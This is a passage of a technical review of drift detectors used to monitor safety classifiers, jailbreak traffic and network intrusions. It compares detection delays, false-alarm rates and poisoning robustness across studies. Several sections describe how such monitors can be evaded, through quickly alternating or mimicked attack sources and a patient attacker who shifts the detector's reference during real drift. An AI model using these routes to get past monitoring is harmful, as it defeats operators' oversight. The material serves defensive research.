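Adversarial suffixes took the longest to detect with DeBERTa and the least time with Llama Guard, so a delay measured for one classifier is of little use for predicting the delay for another.

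These shifts were easy to detect. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference was entirely harmless, so the monitor mainly detected a sudden rise in the share of harmful prompts. The experiments did not test whether the classifiers had become less accurate. Every shift also happened all at once at a known point, after 500 uniform prompts.

The data also had flaws. Leong's program cut each text after 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 compositional prompts. Between 20 and 30 percent of the code-switched texts were refusals by the model meant to write them. Leong, the study's only author, corrected errors in the detector code and repeated all 800 runs in October 2026, which barely changed the results.

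### How the delays compare with theory

If every new prompt scores higher than every prompt in the reference, D is roughly the share of new prompts in the window. In a related test with DeBERTa and a window of 100, the threshold was 0.29, so an alarm would take about 30 new prompts. DeBERTa's measured delays of 24 to 37 items fit this estimate well.

Random differences between two samples shrink with the square root of their length. Doubling the window should therefore lower the threshold by a factor of 1.4 and lengthen the delay by about 41 percent. The measured increase was 15 percent. One possible reason is that the monitor could not raise an alarm until two full windows had passed. In a 500-item harmless stream, the shorter window could cause a false alarm during 300 items, but the longer one during only 100. The longer window may therefore have had an unusually low threshold.

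A detector designed for a specific kind of change could be much faster. Suppose 1 percent of harmless prompts and 90 percent of new ones score above 0.5. Each new prompt provides about 3.8 units of evidence on average, and the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about two items for an average run length of 2,400. The KS monitor takes longer because it is not designed for any particular kind of change.

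That run length is close to the one in the experiment. Before the changes, the 800 runs covered about 160,000 harmless items and raised 68 alarms, or about one per 2,400 items. At the gateway's two million requests a day, that rate would produce more than 800 false alarms daily. A mean delay of 40 items is therefore not a realistic target for a busy service.

### The scan martingale

The KS monitor's false-alarm rates on the harmless control streams ranged from 2.0 percent for Text-Moderation to 9.5 percent for DeBERTa. Leong also tested the scan martingale, a betting method that uses the same settings for every classifier. Its false-alarm rate was between 0 and 1 percent on 200 harmless streams per classifier. However, Leong drew these streams from the same 500 scores used as the reference, so they contained no unfamiliar harmless prompts.

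The method computes a p-value for each score, which is small if the score is unusually high or low compared with the reference. It then multiplies a gambler's wealth by 0.3 · p^(−0.7). A new gambler starts at every item, 50 are active at a time, and the method raises an alarm when one gambler's wealth reaches 1,000 times its starting value. Ville's inequality would limit false alarms over 50 items if the bets were fair, but it does not cover longer streams. Leong therefore treats the measured rates as empirical results, not as a guarantee.

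With 500 reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004, which multiplies the wealth by 14. Three such scores in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A score with p = 0.5 halves the wealth. Even if every new prompt gets the smallest p-value, the wealth grows on average only when new prompts make up at least 16 percent of the stream.

This helps explain why the method works less well with the two large models, whose harmless scores vary widely. A harmful prompt then often has a score that some harmless prompts also reach. In streams where only some prompts changed, the two methods detected the following shares of the shifts:

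| Classifier | Method | 15% of prompts changed | 20% changed | 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | KS | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | Scan martingale | 0% | 13% | 57% |
| ShieldGemma | KS | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma | Scan martingale | 7% | 30% | 77% |

For DeBERTa, whether the scan martingale or the KS test detected more shifts depended on the data. On recorded scores with 20 percent of the prompts changed, the scan martingale detected 93 percent of the shifts, and the KS test detected between 67 and 87 percent, depending on how Leong set the threshold. On artificial scores, the KS test detected all of the shifts, and the scan martingale detected 80 percent.

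### When only a small share of traffic changes

For smaller shares, Leong simulated streams of 5,000 items and compared KS with CUSUM and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives recent scores more weight:

| Method | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 items | 1,421 items |
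| CUSUM | 4% | 931 items | 88 items |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 items | 97 items |

At a 12 percent share, KS found the change in only 55 percent of the streams. A window of 100 contains about 12 new prompts at that share, usually too few to reach the threshold, and they drop out as the window moves on. CUSUM instead keeps adding up the evidence. When the share fell from 12 to 4 percent, CUSUM's delay became 10.6 times as long, close to the factor of nine that the dilution rule predicts.

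The simulation drew its scores from a normal distribution and started every detector when the change began. The detectors' actual false-alarm rates also differed, at 8 percent for KS, 6 percent for CUSUM and 4 percent for EWMA.

Using more reference scores can improve detection without lengthening the window. In another test, the share of changed prompts rose to 30 percent over 50 items. KS detected 4 of 10 such changes with 100 reference scores and all 10 with 500, because the threshold fell from 0.29 to 0.19. The larger reference also removed an apparent advantage of a different betting test, which had used 500 scores from the start.

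Slower changes took longer to detect. When all prompts eventually changed, KS detected the change after 94 items if the transition lasted 50 items, and after 210 if it lasted 200. The formula for ramps predicts that a transition four times as long takes 2.5 times as long to detect, and here it took 2.2 times as long. But the shorter transition was complete before the alarm, so the formula applies only approximately.

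### Mixed traffic

Real users ask for code, stories and advice, and a classifier may score these requests differently even when all are harmless. Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources and ran the KS monitor with the threshold calibrated on the uniform prompts. The monitor's false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6 percent.

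Creative writing was the main cause. DeBERTa rated 62 percent of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed these before the test, but the remaining ones still had noticeably different scores. CUSUM's false-alarm rate was near 100 percent in one run of the experiment and 6.6 percent in another. Leong did not resolve this contradiction, so CUSUM's good results with small shares may not carry over to mixed traffic.

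Results on other kinds of data also favour KS as a first choice. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared several tests over 30 simulated days of monitoring tabular data. KS raised few false alarms and detected drift on up to 90 percent of the affected days. MMD, which compares whole sets of features at once, detected almost nothing with its standard settings. In Leong's study, however, MMD detected all 120 shifts when it used the classifiers' internal representations. The planted drift in the tabular data affected single features, whereas Leong's prompts came from an entirely different source.

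### Choosing a window

An operator can estimate a window length from the traffic rate, the smallest shift that matters and the tolerable number of false alarms. The following procedure extends the earlier calculation for batches to a monitor that compares the mean score of consecutive, non-overlapping windows with a frozen reference.

1. Convert the tolerable number of false alarms into an average run length. One false alarm a week at the gateway means one per 14 million requests.
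2. Express the smallest shift that matters as δ, the change in the mean score in standard deviations. If 5 percent of requests are hostile and score two standard deviations higher than the rest, δ is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.
3. Calculate the window length w = ((z + 1.28)/δ)². Here z is the threshold in standard deviations that a normal window exceeds with probability w divided by the average run length. Since z depends on w, start with a guess and repeat the calculation until w settles. The 1.28 gives a window full of post-change items a 90 percent chance of raising an alarm.
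4. Divide w by the rate of traffic to find how long the window takes to fill.

| Stream | Smallest shift δ | Tolerable false alarms | Window | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, 2 million requests a day | 0.1 | One a week | 2,400 requests | 1.7 minutes |
| Small site, 1,000 requests a day | 0.1 | One a month | 980 requests | 1 day |
| Sensor, one reading an hour | 0.5 | One a year | 57 readings | 2.4 days |

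If the window takes too long to fill, tolerating more false alarms helps only a little. Allowing one a day instead of one a week shortens the gateway's window from 2,400 to 1,900 requests. δ matters much more, since halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 lengthens the window to 8,200 requests. An operator who cares about both large and small shifts can run two windows of different lengths and split the allowed false alarms equally between them, which makes each window only about 7 percent longer. CUSUM is an alternative for small, lasting shifts if it passes a test on the operator's own traffic.

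The reference should be at least five times as long as the window. If both are the same length, random error in the reference makes the threshold about 40 percent higher than it would be with a perfectly known baseline. With a reference five times as long, the increase is about 10 percent.

The formula assumes independent items, so the operator should check the result on recorded traffic that includes all the usual kinds of requests. If sessions or slow sensors triple the variance of long sums, the window must be about three times as long. Fifty short streams cannot confirm a rate of at most one false alarm a week, but three weeks of ordinary traffic without an alarm would support it with about 95 percent confidence, if false alarms occur independently.

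Harmless drift that exceeds δ can cause alarms at any window length. If the gateway's normal mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations in a month, a monitor with a month-old reference will raise an alarm in most windows. The operator then has to renew the reference sooner or accept a larger δ.

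## Experiments on separating harmless from hostile change

Updating the reference after an alarm is safe only if the change that triggered it was harmless, and the alarm itself is poor evidence of that. *Online AutoML* (2026) describes an experiment with poisoned traffic from connected devices. EDDM, a relative of DDM that tracks the distance between a classifier's errors, sometimes raised an alarm during the poisoning, but most of its alarms came at other times.

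No detector can separate an attack from harmless drift if both produce the same data, so every method needs a cue that differs between the two. Researchers have tried several cues, but a method based on any one of them misses attacks that lack that cue.

### Brief outliers and lasting drift

The simplest cue is how long a disturbance lasts. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this cue in a two-channel detector. The detector predicts a number for each item, such as a temperature from the humidity, and compares the prediction with the true value. It estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the errors in a window of past items, then sets a warning limit at μ + 2σ and an outlier limit at μ + 2.6σ.

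If an error exceeds the outlier limit and the next one is back below the warning limit, the first channel classifies the earlier item as an outlier and removes it. The remaining items go to the second channel, which looks for drift. Suppose the limits are 1.0 and 1.3 degrees. An item with an error of 4.0 is removed as an outlier if the sequence of errors is 0.3, 4.0, 0.4, but goes to the second channel if the sequence is 0.3, 4.0, 3.8, 4.1. The detector therefore decides about each item only after the next one has arrived.

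The drift channel works like Page–Hinkley, but with a smoothed sum. When it reports drift, the detector trains its model on a new window.

Wang and colleagues tested the two-channel detector on artificial streams of 50,000 items. The relation between the features and the target changed after every 1,000 items, either suddenly or over a short transition. They also added random outliers. As outliers became more frequent, the other detectors, including ADWIN and Page–Hinkley, mistook more of them for drift. The two-channel detector kept a higher F1 score for detecting drift.

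The benefit for prediction was less consistent. Wang and colleagues tested six streams with five regression methods each. The two-channel detector had the lowest prediction error in 14 of the 30 combinations, tied for the lowest in 4, and lost to another detector in 12. In one combination it had the highest error of any detector, about five times the lowest. Each detector's error also excluded the items it had classed as outliers or drift, so the detectors were judged on different items. On most of seven small real data sets, the two-channel detector had the lowest median error. For factory workers' productivity, its error was about 4.5 percent, while some other detectors had errors above 6 percent. Nobody had recorded when those data sets drifted, so the results do not show whether the detector recognised drift correctly.

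The artificial outliers suited the rule well. They were typically at least 15 times the standard deviation of the ordinary noise, and each occurred independently. When 2 percent of the items were outliers, a stream contained about 1,000 of them but only about 20 adjacent pairs. The tests therefore included few bursts, which are common in attacks.

The detector can distinguish a single exploit from drift because traffic returns to normal afterwards. A password-guessing campaign lasts for hours, and if it raises the errors for long enough, the detector classes it as drift and trains on it. The detector can also make the opposite mistake, since an honest customer who uploads one unusually large file looks like an outlier. It also needs the true value of each item almost immediately, which is realistic for a sensor forecast but not for the gateway's labels.

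### Isolated poison and false concepts

In 2020, most research on poisoning assumed a finite training set, while drift detectors treated every change as genuine. Korycki and Krawczyk studied the two problems together. They distinguished two kinds of poison, isolated items and coherent false concepts, and tested both. A false concept can cancel the adaptation to a real change. It can also waste reviewers' time, because systems that select items for labelling tend to choose unfamiliar ones.

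Their own detector looks at the content of new items. It is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns which feature values and labels tend to occur together. The network reconstructs each item from what it has learned. The reconstruction error is

R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²),

where x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed features and labels, and yₖ is 1 for the item's own class and 0 for every other class. Suppose a request has one feature with the value 0.8 and the label "harmless". If the network returns 0.6 and a 70 percent probability of "harmless", the error is √(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.47. If an attacker changes the label to "hostile" and the network returns the same values, the error is 1.01.

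The detector averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 items and fits a trend line to the averages in a window that adjusts its length. It then tests whether the trend at one batch helps predict the trend at the next. If it does not, the detector reports drift. To protect the network from poisoned data while it learns, the detector limits the influence of items with extreme losses and uses a noise model to switch off inputs whose values look corrupted.

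Korycki and Krawczyk tested drift detectors on six artificial and six real streams of one to ten million items. For isolated poisoning, they gave 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the items a random wrong label. For coherent poisoning, they inserted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 false concepts of 250 items each. They paired every detector with the same type of classifier and measured the classifier's accuracy.

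With 5 or 10 percent wrong labels, accuracy fell but stayed acceptable with all the detectors. With more wrong labels, accuracy with the five established detectors often approached that of guessing, while the new detector prevented any sharp fall even at 25 percent. False concepts lowered accuracy more with far fewer items. A hundred of them, containing 25,000 items or 2.5 percent of a stream of a million, pushed accuracy with the established detectors below that of guessing.

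To summarise the results, Korycki and Krawczyk define a relative loss of robustness,

(M₀ − Mₗ) / M₀,

where M₀ is the accuracy on the clean stream and Mₗ the accuracy at poisoning level l. A fall from 90 to 60 percent gives a loss of 0.33, so lower values should be better. However, their tables treat higher values as better. Their formula for combining the five levels also cannot give more than 0.2, while the tables contain values up to 0.95. The numbers can therefore rank the detectors, but they do not show how much accuracy each one lost. The next table averages them over the twelve streams, with higher values taken as better. WSTD, which compares older and recent errors with a rank test, was the best of the established detectors.

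| Poisoning | Share of items with labels | EDDM | WSTD | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated items | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Isolated items | 5–30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The robustness came from the two additions. Averaged over full and sparse labelling, the complete detector scored 0.76 against isolated items and 0.70 against false concepts. Without them, the network scored 0.58 and 0.35. Limiting extreme losses helped more against isolated items, and the noise model more against false concepts.

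Both additions identify poison by how badly it fits the current data, but real drift also fits badly at first. In these tests, duration alone might have separated the two, because each false concept had only 250 items in a stream of at least a million. Duration would not help against an attacker who sustains a false concept or moves it gradually away from normal data. The simulated attacker also chose wrong labels at random and never reacted to the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk did not report how often the detector mistook poison for drift or the reverse, so the classifier's accuracy is only indirect evidence that the detector can distinguish them.

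More recent experiments include attacks designed with the drift detector in mind. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that larger changes or more poison can make an attack less successful when the detector relies on reconstruction. A test with 25 percent poison is therefore not necessarily harder than one with 5 percent.

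### Accounts and their contacts

Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, also use a restricted Boltzmann machine, but theirs needs no attack labels and uses information about an item's surroundings. They study networks of accounts, such as cryptocurrency wallets linked by payments. People who deal with each other tend to behave alike. If payments grow throughout the network, an account and its contacts change together, so they stay similar. A newly created hostile account can copy the behaviour of honest ones, but it has no history of dealing with them.

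The detector averages the features of an account's contacts and measures how much this context improves the model's fit to the account itself. For one hidden unit of the network, the improvement is

softplus(f + c) − softplus(f), with softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ),

where f is the input from the account's own features and c the input from its context. If f = 1 and a matching context adds c = 2, the improvement is 1.74. If the account has no contacts, c is 0 and so is the improvement. If the context contradicts the features and c is −1, the result is −0.62. The detector adds up these values over all hidden units and flags accounts with a low total. Its threshold is the total that 95 percent of a held-out set of presumably honest accounts exceed.

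Bayram and Cordy simulated four attacks on a network of about 153,000 Ethereum accounts and another of about 11,000 Reddit users. In two, the new account's context was random noise. In the other two, the attacker linked the account to 50 decoys that imitated honest users, or to the ten honest accounts with the most connections. The detector's AUC was at least 0.96 in every case. Over 20 steps of drift, its false-alarm rate stayed near the 5 percent target, while the rate for an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine rose to between 89 and 100 percent.

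The model and threshold stayed fixed during the drift test, which is a considerable advantage because an attacker cannot gradually poison a detector that does not update. If a cue stays stable while everything else drifts, the operator does not have to choose between adapting to drift and resisting poisoning. But this requires accounts and their contacts to drift together. A customer who adopts a new client program long before any of their contacts could look like an intruder for a while.

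Hijacked accounts would be harder to recognise, because they keep the contacts that their owners built up over years. An attacker who patiently trades with honest users could also acquire a plausible context. Bayram and Cordy apply their argument to early-stage accounts and assume that the attacker cannot change existing accounts. They do not consider attacks that manipulate the training network or its labels. The AUC of 0.96 excludes attackers with full access to the model, whom they tested separately.

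### A list of known attack sources

An operator can also list the changes that should not cause an alarm. WATCH tolerates changes in the mix of inputs that its weights can explain. Persist-3, described in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026), tolerates switches between known methods of attacking a language model. It is meant to raise an alarm only when none of the known methods explains a stream of attack prompts.

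The detector uses the numbers that the language model computes internally while it processes a prompt, before it returns an answer. It compresses them to at most 32 and measures the prompt's distance from the average prompt of each known source. A source is one attack method applied to one language model. The detector then computes a conformal p-value for each source k:

pₖ = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far from source k) / (nₖ + 1),

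where nₖ is the number of calibration prompts from that source. If 4 of 99 are at least as far away as the new prompt, pₖ is 0.05. The evidence against the source is −log pₖ, which is 3.0 in this case. Prompts that really come from a source give an average of about 1 against it.

Persist-3 averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if the smallest of these averages stays at or above a threshold (2.56 in the main test) for three steps in a row. The table shows a simplified case with two known sources, A and B.

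| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All from a new source | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Only the new source exceeds the threshold, but the switch from A to B comes close, because neither source alone fits a window containing prompts from both. A switch between known sources can trigger an alarm only until 12 prompts from the second source have arrived, because the decision uses three consecutive windows of ten prompts, which together cover 12. In a test with shorter streams, all 507 first alarms after such a switch came within 11 prompts.

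The three-step rule improves detection because chance crossings rarely last three steps, which allows a lower threshold. Qian and colleagues set the threshold using only known sources. In the shorter streams, Persist-3 detected 47 percent of the new sources after an average of 8.9 prompts. If it had required only one crossing, with a correspondingly higher threshold, it would have detected 21 percent after an average of 7.8 prompts.

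The main test covered eleven attack methods, four language models and two collections of harmful requests. Qian and colleagues ran 330 configurations, withholding one attack method in each and treating the others as known. Each stream had 1,000 prompts, with any change of source after the 500th. They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which applies the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure to the same p-values and adds a safety margin for the limited calibration data; SR-RAW omits this margin.

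| Method | New sources detected | Alarms after switches between known sources |
|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW, full history | 64.8% | 0.3% |
| SR-DKW, last ten prompts | 37.7% | 0.3% |
| SR-RAW, full history | 72.0% | 0% |
| SR-RAW, last ten prompts | 54.5% | 0.5% |

Neither Persist-3 nor the full-history version of SR-DKW raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source, while SR-RAW raised eight. Both SR methods lost a large part of their detections when Qian and colleagues limited them to ten prompts, which is the clearest evidence for the value of a long memory. Persist-3 and SR-DKW also combine the sources differently, so memory may not explain the whole gap between them. Because there were only eleven attack methods, the 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 33.5 to 62.7 percent for Persist-3 and from 49.0 to 79.3 percent for SR-DKW.

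A detector with a long memory also accumulates chance evidence of change. In another test with fixed thresholds, Qian and colleagues lengthened streams from a single known source from 40 to 1,000 prompts. The share of streams with a false alarm rose from 0 to 14.8 percent for SR-DKW, but only from 0.05 to 1 percent for Persist-3. An operator who chooses SR-DKW for its higher detection rate therefore has to calibrate it on streams as long as those it will monitor.

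New sources were detected more often when they lay farther from the nearest known source, with a correlation of 0.98 between distance and detection rate across the eleven methods. The distance is the average evidence against the best-matching source minus the alarm threshold, so a close relation follows almost directly from the alarm rule. The theory behind Persist-3 guarantees detection if the distance is positive and the window is long enough, but the required window can be much longer than ten prompts. With eight known sources, 100 calibration prompts for each and a distance of 1, guaranteeing a detection rate of 90 percent takes a window of about 59 prompts.

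An attacker therefore provides little or no cue if the language model represents their prompts much like those from a known source. The cue is also weaker when sources alternate quickly. When new and known sources alternated every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45 percent of the segments from the new source. When they alternated every three prompts, it did so in only 8 percent, although 61 percent of the streams still had an alarm in at least one such segment. Qian and colleagues did not test an attacker who observes the detector and adapts to it.

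### Added protection on two guardrails

Qian and colleagues also combined the detectors with MTK and Prompt Guard 2, two existing guardrails that judge each prompt separately. After an alarm, the combined system sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. They replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2, an older language model, and counted how many of 1,729 originally successful attack prompts each system would have stopped. The table gives averages over 50 configurations.

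| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

These gains assume that the stricter review always prevents a harmful answer. With Persist-3, the system sent 14 more prompts to review for each additional attack it stopped with MTK, and 19 with Prompt Guard 2. An added detector cannot lower the share of attacks stopped, because it only adds reviews. A fair test would compare it with another alarm that triggers the same number of reviews. Qian and colleagues tried an alarm based on the guardrails' own risk scores, which stopped no additional attacks, but they had calibrated it differently.

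Every prompt in these experiments belonged to an attack, so the low false-alarm rates apply only to switches between known attacks and do not show how often harmless users would trigger an alarm. Ordinary requests for recipes or computer code may also match none of the known attack sources, so Persist-3 could raise an alarm on them. At the gateway, another system would first have to pick out the attack prompts, and it would be most likely to miss new attacks. The operators could add harmless kinds of request to the list of known sources, but requests from a new client program would not be on it when the program first appeared.

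Persist-3 also raised false alarms on mixed traffic, in 61 percent of the streams where the source changed every five prompts but stayed within the known list. A service that receives prompts from many attackers at once would probably have to monitor each account separately, and an account that sends fewer than ten prompts would never fill a window.

### A patient attacker during real drift

None of these experiments tested an attacker who waits for real drift and uses it as cover. Wang and colleagues placed their outliers at random, so some fell near a drift only by chance. Korycki and Krawczyk's simulated attacker did not time the poison to match real drift. The streams used for Persist-3 contained no harmless traffic that could drift.

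Such an attacker could act at the gateway during the six weeks when users are installing a new client program. Suppose the attacker controls long-established accounts, installs the program on them, and makes their requests slightly larger each day. The change lasts, so it does not look like a brief outlier. The detector learns to reconstruct the new format from honest requests, and the hijacked accounts keep their old contacts. A list of known attacks does not help if each request is harmless in itself and only shifts the detector's reference.

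A suitable experiment would replay the same recorded drift many times, with and without the attack, using the same detector settings throughout. If the detector raised an alarm in 60 percent of the attacked runs and 55 percent of the clean ones, it would hardly be responding to the attack. The simulated attacker should see which requests the detector accepts and adjust the next ones to match. The experiment should also record when the detector first accepts a real exploit, because an alarm after that point can't prevent the harm.

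## Records of real traffic over months and years

### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) replayed prompts from February to December 2023 in date order to test a jailbreak detector trained on one month of labelled prompts and then left unchanged. At a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, the detector initially missed 0.2 percent of attacks, but nine months later it missed 5.5 percent.

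Only part of this material is real traffic. The 19,650 harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and a public chatbot. Only 54 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks came from those conversations, and about 900 came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 simulate what attackers might have sent. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreak templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on them, and drew ten for each day. About half of the draws favoured templates with many votes, and the rest favoured templates that were gaining votes quickly. The dates therefore show when a template was popular on the website, which may not be when people used it against a model.

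Piet and colleagues assigned the labels long after users had written the prompts. They sorted the forum posts partly by hand and partly by key phrases. For WildChat, they had a language model answer the prompts, ran a moderation tool over the answers, and read the 1,200 prompts whose answers the tool flagged. A jailbreak is therefore labeled harmless if it failed against this model or if the tool missed its answer.

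The 54 jailbreaks make up about 0.27 percent of the WildChat prompts, compared with one in six prompts in the whole benchmark. At the WildChat rate, the gateway would receive about 5,500 jailbreaks among its two million daily requests. A detector that flags 0.1 percent of harmless prompts would add 2,000 false alarms a day, and one that flags 1 percent would add 20,000.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

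Labelling every prompt by hand would be too expensive, so each week Piet and colleagues label the new prompts with the current version of the detector. They then train a new version on all the prompts so far, treating those labels as correct. With 0.1 percent of harmless prompts flagged, this raised the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period from 95.8 percent with a fixed detector to 99.7 percent. Weekly human labels gave the same result. Over ten repetitions, the fixed detector's figure was uncertain by about two percentage points.

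The next table shows how the result depends on the human labels available at the start. The last two columns give the share of jailbreaks caught when the detector flags 1 or 0.3 percent of harmless prompts.

| Human labels at the start | Weekly retraining | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| One month | Own labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One month | Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
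| One week | None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| One week | Own labels | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| One week | Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With only one week of human labels, retraining the detector on its own labels made it half a point worse at the looser threshold and better at the stricter one. Piet and colleagues ran these variants only once, so the loss may be due to chance. Retraining monthly instead of weekly removed nearly all of the gain at the stricter threshold.

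Attempts to reduce computation also had drawbacks. After a month of human labels, a detector that retrained only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about caught 97.8 percent at the looser threshold, about the same as without retraining. Another version reduced computation by training only a final classification layer and freezing the rest of the network. Training on its own labels lowered its result from 96.4 to 95.6 percent.

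Self-labelling works as long as the current detector still recognises most new jailbreaks. Any it misses are labelled harmless and contaminate the training set. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers neither know about the detector nor adapt to it, so the replay does not show what happens if someone sends many borderline prompts to influence the next week's training.

A separate monitor, built for attacks unlike any in the training data, judges a prompt by its effect. If the model's answer is harmful, a second language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request in the prompt. The monitor then combines the jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt.

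The monitor flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts and caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5 percent of all jailbreaks. It added little to the retrained detector on the replayed prompts, raising the share caught from 99.8 to 99.9 percent and the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1 to 1.1 percent. It helped much more with 2,800 prompts that Piet and colleagues generated using GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods that the replay did not include. Among those that produced a harmful answer, the monitor caught 79 percent of the GCG prompts and 51 percent of the AutoDAN prompts, while the detector caught 14 and 10 percent.

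Qian and colleagues point out that no one can tell whether a jailbreak will succeed when the prompt arrives. The monitor has to wait for the answer, so it is better suited to alerting analysts to a new kind of attack than to blocking the first examples of it.

### Intrusion records over a decade

Kyoto University recorded traffic to 348 honeypots from November 2006 to December 2015. A honeypot is a machine set up to look like an ordinary vulnerable computer in order to attract attackers. It never requests a connection, so almost all the traffic it receives is unsolicited and is labeled hostile. This traffic can be labeled as it arrives, without a reviewer, but harmless stray connections are then labeled as attacks. Attacks make up 89.5 percent of the record, far more than in ordinary traffic.

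In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) trained eleven anomaly detectors on data from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on other items from those years and on items from later years. The table gives the AUC for five of the detectors. Deep SVDD is a neural network that maps normal items close to a single point, COPOD is a statistical method, and BERT is a language model that treats the features of a connection as words.

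| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| COPOD | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Ten of the eleven detectors ended below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. By then, normal traffic had moved far from the training data, while attacks had come to resemble the normal traffic of the training years. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one cause was DNS traffic, which is used to look up internet addresses. Its share rose from 4 percent in 2013 to 37 percent in 2014. BERT's monthly results on normal items declined slowly for years, then dropped abruptly just before 2014.

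Testing only on items from the training years would have hidden this collapse. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) likewise warns that a snapshot of any security data cannot show drift, however researchers split it. It therefore recommends collections such as LAMDA, which contains dated Android malware from several years.

Later work on the Kyoto record tried to update detectors without human labels. In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) trained a network on data from 2007, updated it with 2011 data that it had labelled itself, and tested it on data from 2011 to 2014. They report F1 scores up to 11.7 percent higher than those of a competing method. They also added two laboratory collections with documented changes because, they note, the creators of the Kyoto record do not explain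 its shifts. However, 98 percent of the normal items in the later collection were synthetic, so that test is weak evidence about natural drift.

Detectors decayed less regularly on traffic from a backbone link between Japan and the United States. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) took about three million connections each from January 2011, 2016 and 2021. On the 2021 traffic, a random forest reached an AUC of 0.90 when trained on the same month, 0.61 when trained on 2011, and 0.55 when trained on 2016. For the last figure, the paper gives the training year as 2021, apparently by mistake. The 2011 data gave a better result than the 2016 data, which suggests that age alone does not determine how outdated a detector is. A neural network's AUC fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79 when trained on 2011.

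The labels in this record come from four automatic detectors, each run with three settings, whose alarms were combined by a statistical procedure. Nobody had confirmed the attacks. Traffic without an alarm counts as harmless, so if all the detectors missed an attack, a better classifier that found it would be marked as raising a false alarm. Part of the measured decay may also reflect changes in what the labelling detectors responded to.

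### A year of encrypted connections

Normal behaviour is easier to follow than attacks, because operators can record it continuously. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025) used a year of encrypted connections from the backbone of an internet provider. The classifier identified which of more than a hundred online services a connection belonged to, and did not look for attacks. Trained on the first week and never retrained, it had an average F1 score of 0.55 over the year. With retraining after each drift alarm, it averaged 0.86.

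Accuracy dropped sharply in March, when a change in the monitoring equipment altered the data for most services. Smaller shifts recurred every few months as services renewed the certificates they send at the start of a connection. The data also varied over each week, but this hardly affected accuracy. Incremental drift at the end of the year required a series of retrainings. The record therefore contains sudden, recurring and incremental drift within twelve months, whereas experiments usually introduce one change at a time. A single retraining was sometimes enough for several months, but at other times the classifier needed several in a row because the new behaviour had not yet settled.

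The drift alarm triggered 33 retrainings, or one every 11 days on average. Each time, the classifier immediately received the correct labels for the latest traffic, which an operator looking for attacks would rarely have. When Soukup and colleagues removed the 28 services that drifted most often, the average F1 score rose to 0.91, but the number of retrainings rose to 53.

The rate of decay depends on the task as well as the traffic. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) used the same year of connections but only ten services, and found no noticeable decline over three weeks. After nearly a year without retraining, its classifier still had an F1 score of 0.75. On a record of connections that used QUIC, a newer protocol, the score fell by 10 percentage points within three weeks.

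### Nearly three years on a national network

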